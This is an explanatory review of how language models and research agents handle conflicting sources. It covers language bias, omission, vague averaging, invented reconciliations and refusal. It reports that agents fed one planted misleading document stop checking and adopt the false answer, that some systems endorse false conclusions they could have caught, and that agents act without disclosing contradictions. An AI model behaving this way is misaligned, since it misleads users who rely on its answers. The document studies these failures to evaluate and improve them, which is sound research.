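*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* tested whether a model's choice between conflicting claims depends on the language of each claim. The researchers hid two sentences in a collection of news articles. The sentences gave different surnames for, say, the original singer of an invented band. The researchers then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. If the model chose the claim in the same language both times, language had probably decided its answer. The test covered 12 models in Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish.

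When the prompt asked for only a full name, GPT-5.2 never gave both names in 2,400 attempts on short texts in two languages. Without that instruction, it gave both in 1,113 of 3,000 attempts on short texts, or 37%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano gave both in 12% of attempts on short texts and 0.4% on texts of about 25,000 words. The researchers had set the models to use as little reasoning as possible, so these rates may well understate what the models can do.

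Most consistently, models favored claims in other languages over conflicting claims in Russian. They could find the same facts in collections written entirely in Russian, so poor reading of Russian doesn't explain this. In the longest texts, models also generally preferred claims in Chinese.

The effect seems to be larger than the researchers state. They conclude that factors other than language determined at least 90% of choices, but they reach that figure by dividing the count for a single pair of languages by 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten pairs together. Each pair had only 120. With the correct total, GPT-5 mini's answer followed the language in 97 of 120 comparisons between English and Russian, and 93 of those 97 favoured English. Over all ten pairs, the published counts for long texts imply that the answer followed the language in 10% to 54% of comparisons, depending on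 the model. GPT-5.2 had the highest share. Some of these changes will be noise, but noise would not produce a split of 93 to 4 in favour of English.

The language of the question can also affect which answer a model gives. In the long-text comparisons where language decided GPT-5.2's answer, the model gave the Russian claim 67% of the time when the question was in Russian, and between 9% and 20% of the time when it was in another language. Two people could therefore ask the same question about the same documents in different languages and get different names, without either learning that the documents conflict.

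#### A direct statement

A model may also favour whichever source states an answer outright. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with research agents, models that run their own searches before answering. Each of its 100 tasks has one right answer, which the agent must work out by combining records such as schedules and ledgers. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The records point to Brindle Components, but no single document says so. The researchers then added a short trade review that named Orison Fabrication.

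Adding one misleading document per task cut the accuracy of MiroFlow, an agent running on GPT-5.4, from 70% to 22% in a single run. In a simpler agent, four models that had done well without the misleading documents lost between 66 and 88 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 88.7% to 1.0%.

The agents had usually seen some of the evidence for the right answer. When GPT-5.4 ran in the simpler agent with a misleading document, its searches returned both that document and at least one truthful record in all 100 runs. But it averaged only 4.5 searches, compared with 7.1 without the misleading document, and found a complete chain of records in 16 runs instead of 45. When given all the records directly, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly despite the misleading document. GPT-5.4 could evidently reconcile the evidence, but as an agent it often stopped searching once it found something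 that looked like an answer.

Changing the apparent source helped only somewhat. When the false answer was attributed to a trade review, GPT-5.4 adopted it on 84% of the tasks it had previously solved, compared with 54% when it was attributed to a hedged, anonymous forum post. An official audit report was no more persuasive than the trade review. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised accuracy from 12% to 28%. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64–67%, although users would seldom know to give that warning.

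These tasks require the agent to decide which answer the evidence supports. Presenting Brindle and Orison as equally likely would be wrong, because the records rule Orison out. The *DRNOISE* results show that the answer an agent keeps can be the worse-supported one. They don't show how many responses mentioned the competing evidence, because *DRNOISE* grades only the final answer.

Long reports have the same weakness. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added one misleading document to the material available to several research systems, including Google's Gemini Deep Research. On average, 54.7% of the reports then endorsed the false conclusion as their own, compared with none before. Five models had already identified all the misleading documents when asked to check them, which suggests that the systems were often capable of checking but failed to do so.

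In this experiment, adding more misleading documents did not consistently increase adoption, which seems to contradict the strong effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues found. But the settings differ considerably. Schuster and colleagues repeated an identical table in a short prompt, where repetition had to overcome a preference for the other source. In Zhu and colleagues' reports, one document was often enough for adoption, so a second had less room to increase it.

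### Why omissions are hard to see

An omission can be hard to notice because every sentence in the response can be accurate and properly cited. A reader who checks the citation for "About 50 million people died" will find that figure in the source. To find the other figure, the reader would have to read sources that the response did not cite, which is the work they had hoped to avoid. A refusal or an implausible average gives the reader some reason to be suspicious.

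Automatic checks can miss omissions for the same reason. Measures such as FActScore split a response into claims and check whether the evidence supports each one. Liu and colleagues point out that such a measure can accept a claim if any document supports it, even when another contradicts it. In their example, a response with six claims would earn a perfect score even though four also had evidence against them.

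A different problem with tests that accept only one answer is that their scores don't show whether the model omitted a figure. If a model is shown both 20 million and 50 million but reports only 50 million, its response is marked correct when the accepted answer is 50 million and wrong when it is 20 million.

Omissions may be harder still to notice when a model acts instead of answering, because the user may have no answer to read or citation to check. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested agents on conflicting instructions from two equally legitimate sources. For example, a saved note about the user's setup named one server for deploying an application, while the developer's procedure required another. In 89% of 1,383 runs with three openly available models, the agent disclosed nothing about the contradiction. When it acted by calling a tool, it wrote no accompanying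 text in 98.8% of runs. The conflicts were over what to do rather than over facts, so these rates don't carry over to question answering.

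## Vague averaging: blending conflicting answers into a mean, a range or a general statement

A response can draw on all of the conflicting answers and still hide the conflict. In vague averaging, the model merges them into one statement. For the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, where sources give 20 million and 50 million, that statement could take three forms:

- A mean: "About 35 million people died."
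- A range: "Between 20 and 50 million people died."
- A more general statement: "Tens of millions of people died."

When the answers aren't numbers, a model usually can't blend them into a mean or a range, only into a general statement. One NatConfQA question asks whether cats can pass the coronavirus to humans, and its two reference answers are yes and no. The statement "Cats may play some part in the spread of coronaviruses" is compatible with both, but it doesn't tell cat owners whether their cat could infect them or that the sources disagree.

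Nachshoni and colleagues, who put 17% of errors in this category, do not report how many of them were means, ranges or general statements.

Vague averaging merges conflicting answers into a single statement, while false consensus keeps them separate but presents them as compatible. A range is the form of averaging closest to false consensus because both answers are still visible as its ends, and small changes in its wording matter. "Estimates range from 20 to 50 million" shows that there are several differing estimates. With two sources, this is close to reporting the conflict, but with ten, the reader can't tell whether the estimates are spread evenly or nine of them are near 50 million.

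*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a broader category, "source blending", which its grading instructions define as merging conflicting sources into a single conclusion without any qualification. This would also cover many omissions, since the single conclusion may be one source's answer.

### Gaining ice or losing it

The damage is easiest to see when the answers point in opposite directions. NatConfQA's question about the rate of ice loss in Antarctica has the reference answers +82 and −220 gigatonnes a year (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes). The mean is

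(82 − 220) / 2 = −69

Neither source reports a loss of 69 gigatonnes. The first reports no net loss of ice from Antarctica, and the second reports a loss more than three times as large.

The mean also depends on how much weight each source gets. If the first source has weight *w* and the second has 1 − *w*, the result is

82*w* − 220(1 − *w*) = 302*w* − 220

This is negative when *w* is below about 0.73 and positive when it is above. The weights alone therefore determine whether the answer is a loss or a gain, and the reference answers include no margins of error to justify one weighting over another.

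A range avoids choosing how to weight the sources but doesn't answer the question. "Between a loss of 220 and a gain of 82 gigatonnes" leaves open whether Antarctica is losing ice. The range also includes zero, so a reader could conclude that the ice sheet may be stable, which neither source supports. A general statement such as "Antarctica's ice mass is changing" is true according to both sources but nearly useless, because it gives neither the direction nor the size of the change.

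If the two undated figures describe different periods, a mean would be defensible only as an average over both periods, weighted by their lengths and labelled as such.

The range of 0.45 to 0.8 °C for global warming does less damage. It keeps both figures, and because both are positive, the reader still learns that temperatures have risen. But most people would read the range as one estimate with a margin of error and assume that a value near the middle, such as 0.6 °C, is the most likely. If the two figures are rival estimates, neither source supports 0.6 °C. The reader also has no reason to ask why the figures differ, and so won't discover whether one source is unreliable or the two measured different things.

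### What a single figure can conceal

An experiment by Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, shows how uneven the weights behind a single figure can be. They gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a quantity, such as the share of customers a company retains, and asked for one estimate. They then measured how far one chosen source had pulled the estimate away from the others:

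SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the chosen source's figure and *c* is the mean of the other sources. A score of 0 means the estimate equals the mean of the other sources, and 1 means it equals the chosen source's figure. If the chosen source disagrees with three others and the model weights all four equally, the score is 0.25.

In one trial, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, while the other sources gave figures around 82%. Weighting the sources equally would have given about 74%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 52–55%, a score between 0.82 and 0.91, although no source gave a figure in that range.

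The analyst's claim did not deserve that much influence. Its 95% confidence interval was 48.97% to 49.03%, but a sample of 2,400 would normally give an interval about four percentage points wide. The model called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight. When Pradhan and Goley showed it such a claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, it identified this flaw every time.

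Across all trials in which the chosen source stood alone and cited impossible statistics, the six models' average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.67. These averages don't show how often the models blended figures, because a score of 0.5 could also come from a model that adopts each side half the time. The models also had to give a single number, so the experiment can't show how often they average when they are free to report both sides. It does show that someone who reads a blended figure like "about 53%" cannot tell that one source outweighed three others, or that its statistics were impossible.

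### When a range or a mean is right

A range taken from a single source, such as 200 to 300 gigatonnes a year for Greenland's ice loss, shows that source's own uncertainty, not a blend of conflicting answers.

Rounding is also harmless when the differences are small. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, kept a numerical question only if all the sources checked were within 5% of the reference answer. That removed 44 of 1,117 questions. With this tolerance, "about 100" is a fair summary of 98 and 103. The two temperature figures differ by much more, as 0.8 is 78% higher than 0.45. A percentage margin makes sense for quantities but not for calendar years, because 5% of 1918 is almost 96 years.

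A mean can be better than any of the figures behind it if several studies measured the same thing and differ mostly by chance. Medical researchers combine such studies in a meta-analysis. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, give the basic formula as a weighted average:

pooled estimate = Σ*YᵢWᵢ* / Σ*Wᵢ*

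*Yᵢ* is the result of study *i* and *Wᵢ* is its weight. The weight is often 1/*SEᵢ*², where *SEᵢ* is the study's standard error, so more precise studies count for more. The pooled estimate is usually more precise than any single result. A number is therefore not necessarily wrong just because no source reported it.

The handbook, however, allows pooling only when the studies' participants, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough for the result to be meaningful. How similar they must be depends on the question. For example, pooling trials of different drugs may be reasonable if the question is about the average effect of their class, but it is a mistake if the question is about one of those drugs.

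Even similar studies can disagree by more than chance would explain. Deeks and colleagues warn that an average may mislead if results vary considerably, especially if some studies show benefit and others harm. One option they list is not to pool the results. The pooled effect might not match the effect in any real population. For example, a treatment that helps younger patients and harms older ones could have an average effect of zero, which would be wrong for both groups.

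A confidence interval around the average doesn't solve this problem, because it describes uncertainty about the mean. With many studies, it can be very narrow even though the studies disagree widely. To show the spread, Deeks and colleagues recommend a prediction interval:

*M* ± *t* × √(Tau² + *SE*(*M*)²)

*M* is the pooled mean, *SE*(*M*) is its standard error, Tau² is the estimated variance of the true effects across studies, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. They encourage using it when there are about five or more studies.

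Two studies are too few to estimate the spread well. In one of the handbook's examples, one study shows benefit and the other harm. A standard correction for uncertainty about the spread replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 12.71, which makes the confidence interval too wide to be useful. A model with two figures for Antarctic ice has even less information, because the reference answers don't have standard errors.

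A published meta-analysis also usually charts each study's result alongside the pooled one, so readers can see the disagreement. However, Deshpande, Westwood and colleagues write in *Unnecessary pooling of heterogeneous data* that readers often focus on the pooled estimate and ignore the variation, though they offer this as background, not as a finding. If a language model gives only the mean, even a careful reader can't see how much the results vary.

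### Averaging as a deliberate strategy

Database designers had to deal with conflicting values long before language models did. When two databases describe the same object, merging them requires a rule for the values that differ. Bleiholder and Naumann (2006), in *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System*, classified the common rules and gave them memorable names. One of their examples is the film *Snatch*, which one table dates to 2000 and another to 1999. Several of the rules correspond closely to what language models do:

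| Strategy | Result for *Snatch* | Comparable response from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it on | Both years, for the user to sort out | A list, which reports the conflict only if it says that the years conflict |
| No gossiping | No year | Refusal |
| Roll the dice | One of the years, at random | Omission |
| Trust your friends | The year from a preferred source | Adjudication if the response discloses the other year and the reason, otherwise omission |
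| Meet in the middle | 1999.5, if the rule takes the average | Vague averaging |

"Meet in the middle" can use an average, a median or the "most general concept", meaning the narrowest category that includes all the values. The same example tables list *Vanilla Sky* as both science fiction and comedy, and the narrowest category that includes both might be just "film". Blending conflicting values into a mean or a general statement was therefore a standard database operation twenty years ago.

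Bleiholder and Naumann point out that a drawback of this strategy is that a newly created value usually can't be traced to a source, while a value selected from the existing ones can. A chatbot that cites its sources has the same problem, because no page about Antarctica would support the figure −69 if the model calculated it itself.

Averaging is easier to defend in a database than in a chatbot's answer, for two reasons. First, *Data fusion* (Bleiholder and Naumann, 2008) describes the aim as combining several records into "a single, consistent, and clean representation". A column may have room for only one value, whereas a sentence can give two. Second, the user of Bleiholder and Naumann's system selects a function for each column, such as the maximum for ages, and so knows how the program produced each value. Someone who asks a chatbot a question hasn't chosen a rule and may not know that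 any averaging took place.

More recent software can keep conflicting values separate for longer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DataRecycle*, describe a system that collects figures from the web and records what each one measures, its unit, and the time and scope it applies to. In their hypothetical example, a search for Tesla's annual car sales in Germany returns 200,000 and 250,000, which are figures for different years. The mean, 225,000, would be the correct annual average over the two years but the wrong figure for either year. When comparable figures still disagree, the system shows the distribution of reported values and links them to their sources.

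### The case for less specific answers

A serious argument for vagueness is that a correct but less specific answer is usually better than a precise mistake. People also often leave out details they are unsure of.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, developed this idea for language models. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right. Their method, DRAG, samples several answers from a model and has a model state what they have in common, here "1958". If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, the response is "I don't know".

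Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on 12,452 questions, each with correct answers at several levels of detail. With the medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, an older model, ordinary answers were wrong about 50% of the time. DRAG reduced this to between 35% and 37%, and so did allowing the model to say "I don't know". But DRAG left only 7% of questions unanswered, compared with 20% when the model could say "I don't know", because it gave many more answers that were correct but less specific. Some of the gain may come from luck, since a vague answer is easier to guess. Yona and colleagues note that a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a person's name.

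Later methods control the loss of detail more closely. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, group a model's sampled answers into progressively larger sets and write a less specific claim to cover each set. They then use questions with known answers to choose a level of vagueness that keeps the error rate below a set limit.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the idea to longer texts. Their method splits a response into individual claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. It replaces any doubtful claim with the most specific version that the model is sufficiently sure of, so that an exact birth date might become a month or a year. To measure how much information survives, they compare the number of things a claim could be true of, |*E_c*|, with the number of things of that type, |*E*|:

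*I*(*c*) = 1 − log|*E_c*| / log|*E*|

"Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, based on counts of people in Wikidata, an online knowledge base. In tests with GPT-5.2 and four other models, making doubtful claims vaguer balanced accuracy and retained information better than deleting them did. On biographies, it lowered a combined measure of error across different levels of retained information by about 21% on average.

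"Tens of millions" is a less honest answer about the influenza pandemic than "1958" is about Bils, because it leaves out details that the model was given. The two death tolls come from documents that the reader could consult. The three birth dates were only one model's guesses about an undisputed fact, and a reader would learn nothing useful from seeing them.

Low confidence can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that it has read two contradictory sources, and a method based only on the model's confidence may not distinguish between these cases. Yona and colleagues had their models answer from memory, and the other two methods also start from a model's own answers, so none of these results show that making answers vaguer is a good way to handle conflicting documents.

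Less specific answers can also hide an ambiguity in the question. Jiang and colleagues use "When did Brexit happen?" as an example, with 2020, 2019 and 2016 as possible answers. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 and left in 2020. "Between 2016 and 2020" would cover all three answers, but it would present the vote and the departure as one event with an uncertain date.

A response can be less specific and still report a conflict. Goren and colleagues recommend that systems used for high-stakes questions disclose when they have made a claim vaguer. For the pandemic, a response could state what the sources agree on and then how they differ: "The toll was in the tens of millions, but one source gives 20 million and another 50 million."

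### A test for a blended statement

A reader with access to the sources can check a blended statement by asking two questions:

1. Could the people behind each source present this statement as their own finding?
2. If so, is it detailed enough to answer the question?

A loss of 69 gigatonnes fails the first question because nobody found that figure. The answer "between 0.45 and 0.8 °C" also fails it. The range contains the correct figure whichever source is right, but researchers who had found a rise of 0.45 °C would not report that it might be 0.8 °C.

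"Tens of millions of people died" passes the first question because it follows from both estimates. Whether it passes the second depends on what the user asked. It fully answers "Did the 1918 pandemic kill more than ten million people?", but if the user asked how many people died, it hides a disagreement of 30 million. The statement about cats fails in the same way because it leaves out the point on which the sources differ.

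The test applies only to claims presented as plain fact. It doesn't apply to "Estimates range from 20 to 50 million", which describes the sources. A pooled result is also acceptable if the response says it is pooled and the studies were suitable for pooling. A reader can check whether a model built a range itself by searching the cited pages for both ends. If the two ends appear only on separate pages, the range is probably a blend.

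## False consensus: giving every answer as if they agreed

A response can present conflicting answers as if they were all true either by listing them together or by inventing an explanation that reconciles them. A list might read, "Global temperature has risen by 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C." An invented reconciliation, in an example from Nachshoni and colleagues, reads, "Until 1945, the rise was 0.45 °C, and then 0.8 °C."

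Psychologists also use "false consensus" for people's tendency to overestimate how many others would choose as they did, and *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs this effect for simulated participants. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) use the term for a panel of model judges unanimously accepting a false claim.

Nachshoni and colleagues put 13% of errors in this category. The table their annotator worked from covers both forms and mentions invented information only as a possibility, but their main text describes the same 13% as cases in which models fabricated information. The share with an invented explanation may therefore be smaller than 13%. Models probably invent explanations more often on yes/no questions, which made up half of the sample, because "yes and no" is hardly an answer unless the model adds a condition for each.

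### The border with omission

A response shows false consensus when it gives all the disputed values without saying that they conflict. If it states one value as settled and leaves out the others, the failure is omission. For example, if the references put the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 20 million and 50 million, "About 50 million people died" is an omission. "The pandemic killed 20 million people in its first year and 50 million in all" is false consensus, unless a source gives that breakdown.

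Like an omission, the second response gives only one total. But it does mention the figure of 20 million, which an omission would leave out, and misstates what that figure means.

When a question has three or more reference answers, a response can omit one and present the others as if they agreed. For the question about sea-level rise, a model might write "59 centimetres this century and several metres after that". This leaves out the range of 30 to 130 centimetres and presents two rival forecasts as successive stages.

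Citations can also make an omission look like false consensus. In an example from *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, a response gives the year 1945 and cites a source that contradicts it as if the source supported it. The response contains only one answer, so it is an omission by the rule above, but a reader who sees only the row of citations may think the sources agree.

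Sometimes a passage only implies the conflicting answer. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) contains 253 questions based on contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged. One asks how many people survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*. One passage gives a number of survivors, and another reports that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard died, which implies a different number, 764. A response that combined the first passage's number of survivors with the second's death toll would present incompatible figures as one account. This is best treated as false consensus, although a program searching for "764" would record an omission.

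### Invented and true reconciliations

Explaining why two figures differ is often the most helpful thing a response can do. To tell a true explanation from an invented one, a reader can check whether the passages state the difference in period, place or definition. For example, the passages in NatConfQA give the sky conditions for each of the two water vapour ranges. The stated condition must also apply to the figure, so a passage that mentions 1945 in another context would not support "0.45 °C until 1945".

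*Consensus or Conflict?* prints the 1945 example without its passages, so readers cannot apply the test to it. The response is still a poor answer to the question, which was how much temperatures have risen since 1900. If the two figures are successive rises, they add up to 1.25 °C, which matches neither reference answer. If the 0.8 °C already includes the other figure, the model has chosen one estimate and treated the other as part of it.

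The invented explanation may also hide a true one. If the 0.45 °C is Patrick Michaels's figure for the greenhouse share alone, a reader who accepts the explanation about 1945 has no reason to find that out.

Some invented explanations fit every source. Another *WikiContradict* question is how many monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, a French liqueur. The answer is three in one passage and only two monks at the Grande Chartreuse monastery in the other. A model could reconcile the passages by writing that the third monk lives elsewhere. That might be true, but the explanation is invented unless a passage places a third monk elsewhere.

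A harder case is an explanation that is true but comes from outside the passages. Cheng and colleagues include a question about the length of a British prime minister's term. According to one text, prime ministers serve as long as they have the monarch's confidence, while according to the other, the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 sets their term at five years. The Act governed the length of parliaments, not prime ministers' terms, so a model with this information could correctly explain the apparent conflict. It should then make clear that the explanation is its own and that the second text is mistaken. Otherwise, the reader can't tell the explanation apart from the story about the third monk.

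When a model has only a possible explanation for a conflict, it can report the conflict and label the explanation as a guess: "The figures may cover different periods, but the sources don't specify them." This adds a few words and gives the reader an explanation to check.

Research agents may be especially prone to false consensus because they don't always read their sources in full. An abstract often gives a study's main figure without the definitions needed to compare it with another study's. The design of *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant for independent groups, requires the agent to point out disagreements between papers in its synthesis and to show in each citation whether it read only the abstract. The design does not show how often the agent meets these requirements.

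### Why false consensus passes common checks

A check that only looks for the reference answers will accept false consensus, because they are all there. Nachshoni and colleagues define answer recall for a response *y* as

answer recall = (1/*m*) Σ *J*(*aᵢ*, *y*)

where *m* is the number of reference answers and *J*(*aᵢ*, *y*) is 1 if a judge finds answer *aᵢ* in the response and 0 if not. For the two temperature figures, an omission scores 1/2. The response about 1945 scores 2/2, the same as a response that reports the conflict. Conflict recall does separate them: the response about 1945 scores 0 out of 1, and the reported conflict scores 1 out of 1.

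Checking whether the answers come from the passages may not help either. Nachshoni and colleagues have a model split each response into short answers and look for each one in the passages. If it extracts "0.45 °C" and "0.8 °C", both pass. The check can catch the invented link between the two figures only if the extracted answer keeps "until 1945" with its figure. A person who follows the citations could also be misled, since both figures are on the cited pages and only the link has no source.

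That link can itself cause harm. Asked about cats and the coronavirus, a model might write that cats can infect people indoors but not outdoors. Neither source contains this rule, but a cat owner might follow it. Simply listing both answers is a smaller error, because it implies that both are true but adds no claim about when or where each applies.

### Is it worse than omission?

Evaluators disagree about whether it is worse to combine conflicting answers without noting the conflict or to give only one of them. Cheng and colleagues prefer "integration", in which a model suggests that both answers are acceptable, to an unexplained choice. Hou and colleagues grade a response as incorrect if it combines two contradictory answers without indicating the contradiction, but as partially correct if it gives only one of them. Nachshoni and colleagues count both behaviors as errors and do not rank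 them.

Hou and colleagues illustrate their rule with the age of Maria Branyas Morera, then the world's oldest verified living person, which is 115 in one reference answer and 117 in the other. The table shows their grades for four responses and how the definitions from the other two schemes apply to each.

| Response | Hou and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Nachshoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
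| One source gives 117, but another gives 115 | Correct | Relatively objective | No error |
| She is either 117 or 115 | Correct | Relatively objective | No error, if the annotator accepts "or" as a clear contrast |
| She is both 115 and 117 | Incorrect | Relatively objective, if it counts as integration | False consensus |
| She is 117 | Partially correct | Least desirable, if unexplained | Omission |

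The second and third responses are worded almost identically but mean very different things. "Either" implies that only one age can be right. Hou and colleagues reject "both" because "a person cannot have two ages at the same time."

They also give only partial credit to a response that mentions both answers but prefers one. In their example, a response notes that some sources count 193 members of the United Nations but states that there are 194. The correct number is 193, yet a response that preferred 193 would receive the same grade, because they treat the two Wikipedia passages as equally credible. As a result, a well-supported choice between the answers gets the same grade as a response that omits one of them.

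#### The case for each ranking

The best argument for Hou and colleagues' ranking is that a response that omits one age and gives only 117 might be right, but a response that gives both ages as true must be wrong, because at most one of them can be correct.

The best argument for Cheng and colleagues' ranking is that readers can notice a conflict when the model lists both answers, but not when it omits one. Someone who reads "115 and 117" has both figures and can see that something is wrong. Listing both also prevents the model's bias from determining which figure the reader sees.

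Giving both answers is also right when the question is ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues found that ambiguity was the main reason for wrong labels in their data. For example, "Who was the president of the United States?" has many correct answers, depending on the date.

Other conflicts don't affect the answer. One example is the question of whether pickled cucumbers are ever red. Two texts disagree about whether the pepper powder in a Korean cucumber dish is red or green, but they agree that another kind of pickle is made with a red drink mix. A response can use that point of agreement and ignore the disagreement.

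Part of the dispute may come from the definition of integration. Cheng and colleagues view integration favourably because, they write, such responses point out the conflict, but their definition doesn't require this. An integrated response that mentions the conflict would count as a reported conflict in NatConfQA; otherwise it would be false consensus. Integration made up about a quarter of the responses from each of the two models Cheng and colleagues tested, but they don't report how many of those responses mentioned a conflict. They note that models tended to smooth over minor conflicts by combining the parts on which the texts agreed.

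#### Which ranking suits which reader

Whether a plain list misleads depends largely on whether the reader can tell that the answers can't all be true. Readers know that a person has one age, so "115 and 117" works as a crude warning. With "0.45 °C and 0.8 °C", a reader might assume that the figures are for different periods or regions. Lists of a drug's effects are riskier still, because a drug can have many effects, so nothing in the list would look wrong.

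Which answer is better also depends on how it will be used. A journalist who plans to check the sources is better off with a list of both figures than with an answer that omits one. Someone who needs a single value and won't check it may do better with one answer that has a fair chance of being right. A program that copies answers into a database could do worse with a list, for instance by storing two conflicting death tolls as separate events.

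An invented reconciliation is harder to defend than a plain list for any of these readers, because it removes the visible conflict that makes a list useful and adds a claim that may be false. The two therefore deserve different grades. When the answers obviously exclude each other, a plain list seems less harmful than an omission, while an invented reconciliation is usually more harmful. None of the three schemes makes this distinction, which may be one reason they disagree.

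### Search assistants and research agents

Direct evidence from deployed systems is scarce, because researchers seldom separate false consensus from omission. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* reports on 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. In 32 of them (12.5%), the assistant encountered a conflict but did not acknowledge it. This count includes answers that gave only one side.

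The 12.5% figure probably understates the problem because grading stopped at the first failed check. 112 answers had already failed on their citations or on the independence of their sources. Only the other 144 were checked for conflicts, and 32 of them (22%) failed that check. All 256 answers had passed Tencent's own test of the final answer, so a developer relying only on that test would have seen no reason to improve the system.

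The earlier failures also created an appearance of agreement through their citations. In 85 answers, the assistant cited several pages that did not support the claim independently, typically because they traced back to the same original source. A reader who counted the citations would think more sources had confirmed the claim than had done so.

Long research reports have a similar problem. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, ran two research agents on 100 tasks each and had GPT-5 check the full record of each run for errors. One error category combines overlooking contradictions with relying too heavily on one source. It applied to 10 runs of Open Deep Research, which used GPT-5, and 23 of Step Deep Research, which used Step-3.5-Flash. These figures also mix omission with false consensus and depend on a single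 model judge.

Most of these runs, 9 of the 10 for Open Deep Research and 18 of the 23 for Step Deep Research, also contained claims that the retrieved sources did not support. Yu and colleagues call the combination dangerous and suggest that one failure can lead to another, but their counts support a link only for Open Deep Research. That agent made unsupported claims in just 16 of its other 90 runs (18%). For Step Deep Research, the rate was 81% in the other 77 runs and 78% in the runs with a neglected contradiction.

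## Refusal: giving no answer when sources disagree

A model that has read estimates of 20 million and 50 million deaths for the 1918 influenza pandemic can avoid settling on a total in several ways. Researchers use "refusal", "abstention" and similar words for at least four kinds of response:

- An irrelevant reply comments on the subject without answering: "The 1918 influenza pandemic spread around the world."
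- A bare refusal gives neither an answer nor a reason: "I cannot answer this question."
- A conflict notice states that the sources disagree, but not what they claim: "The sources give conflicting death tolls."
- A full report gives the competing answers and declines to pick one: "One source gives 20 million and another 50 million, and neither explains the difference."

A full report counts as a reported conflict and is not an error when the evidence favours neither answer. The other three responses leave out both figures, though a user who gets a conflict notice at least learns that there is a dispute to look into.

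An irrelevant reply can resemble vague averaging because both are general statements, but a model could write an irrelevant reply without reading the sources. "Tens of millions of people died" is a vague average based on the two estimates of the death toll, while "The pandemic spread around the world" is an irrelevant reply that uses neither.

### Which responses count as refusals

The refusal category in NatConfQA covers irrelevant replies and bare refusals. Nachshoni and colleagues give the example "Greenland is a large landmass covered in ice", in reply to a question about how much ice Greenland loses each year. They describe the refusals they found as general comments related to the question, so few may have been bare refusals. The Greenland example is weak evidence that models refuse to avoid a conflict, because the question's two reference answers are compatible.

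In *ECON*, a model "refrains" when its response states that the evidence conflicts and suggests no answer. Cheng and colleagues count such a response as refraining whether or not it also reports what each text claims.

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention even more broadly. It includes replies that express uncertainty, give conflicting conclusions, or present several perspectives without preferring one. It excludes replies that ignore the question, which it treats as failures to follow instructions.

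| Response | Nachshoni and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reply | Refusal, an error | Not refraining | Not abstention |
| Bare refusal | Refusal, an error | Not refraining, as it doesn't mention the conflict | Abstention |
| Conflict notice | An error, most likely a refusal | Refraining | Abstention |
| Full report | No error | Refraining | Abstention |

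Wen and colleagues also list knowledge conflicts among the situations in which a system should abstain. A full report of the conflicting answers would satisfy both this recommendation and that of Nachshoni and colleagues, although the two seem opposed.

### Why the published rates cannot be compared

Judging by the percentages in *ECON*, Claude 3 Sonnet refrained from answering in about 36% of its responses and Claude 3 Haiku in about 22%. In NatConfQA, refusals made up 5% of errors. That figure is a share of errors, not of all responses, so comparing it with the *ECON* percentages doesn't show that newer models have nearly stopped refusing.

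*ECON*'s rates are shares of all responses, and on that basis NatConfQA's rate is only 2% to 3%. The difference in definitions matters even more, because if all of Sonnet's refraining responses gave both answers, NatConfQA would count none as refusals. The prompts also differed, and NatConfQA's default prompt leaves little room to refuse.

Comparisons within *ECON* are safer. Haiku refrained from answering in 25% of cases where it had no prior belief about the answer and in 14% where it had one, but the lower figure is based on only about five responses. Sonnet's rate was almost the same without a prior belief (36%) as with one (37%).

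Cheng and colleagues also found that models refrained from answering more often as conflicts grew stronger. They tested this with pairs of texts that disagreed on a varying number of facts, and people rated how strongly each pair seemed to conflict. For the question of whether Plato could have agreed with Jain beliefs, the texts in one pair disagreed about when Plato was born, whether he believed in karma, and whether karma is a principle of Jainism.

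A model can reasonably decline to answer when the texts agree on little. However, the number of disagreements is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is possible. Two texts can differ on many side details and still support the same answer, or differ only on the figure the user wants.

### Too little evidence or too many answers

A model may have good reason to refuse if its documents don't contain an answer. Mishra and colleagues test this situation in *From Evidence to Judgment*. In 128 of their 736 examples, the evidence is insufficient and the correct response is a fixed sentence saying so. Two people reviewed all 128 and agreed each time that no defensible answer was possible.

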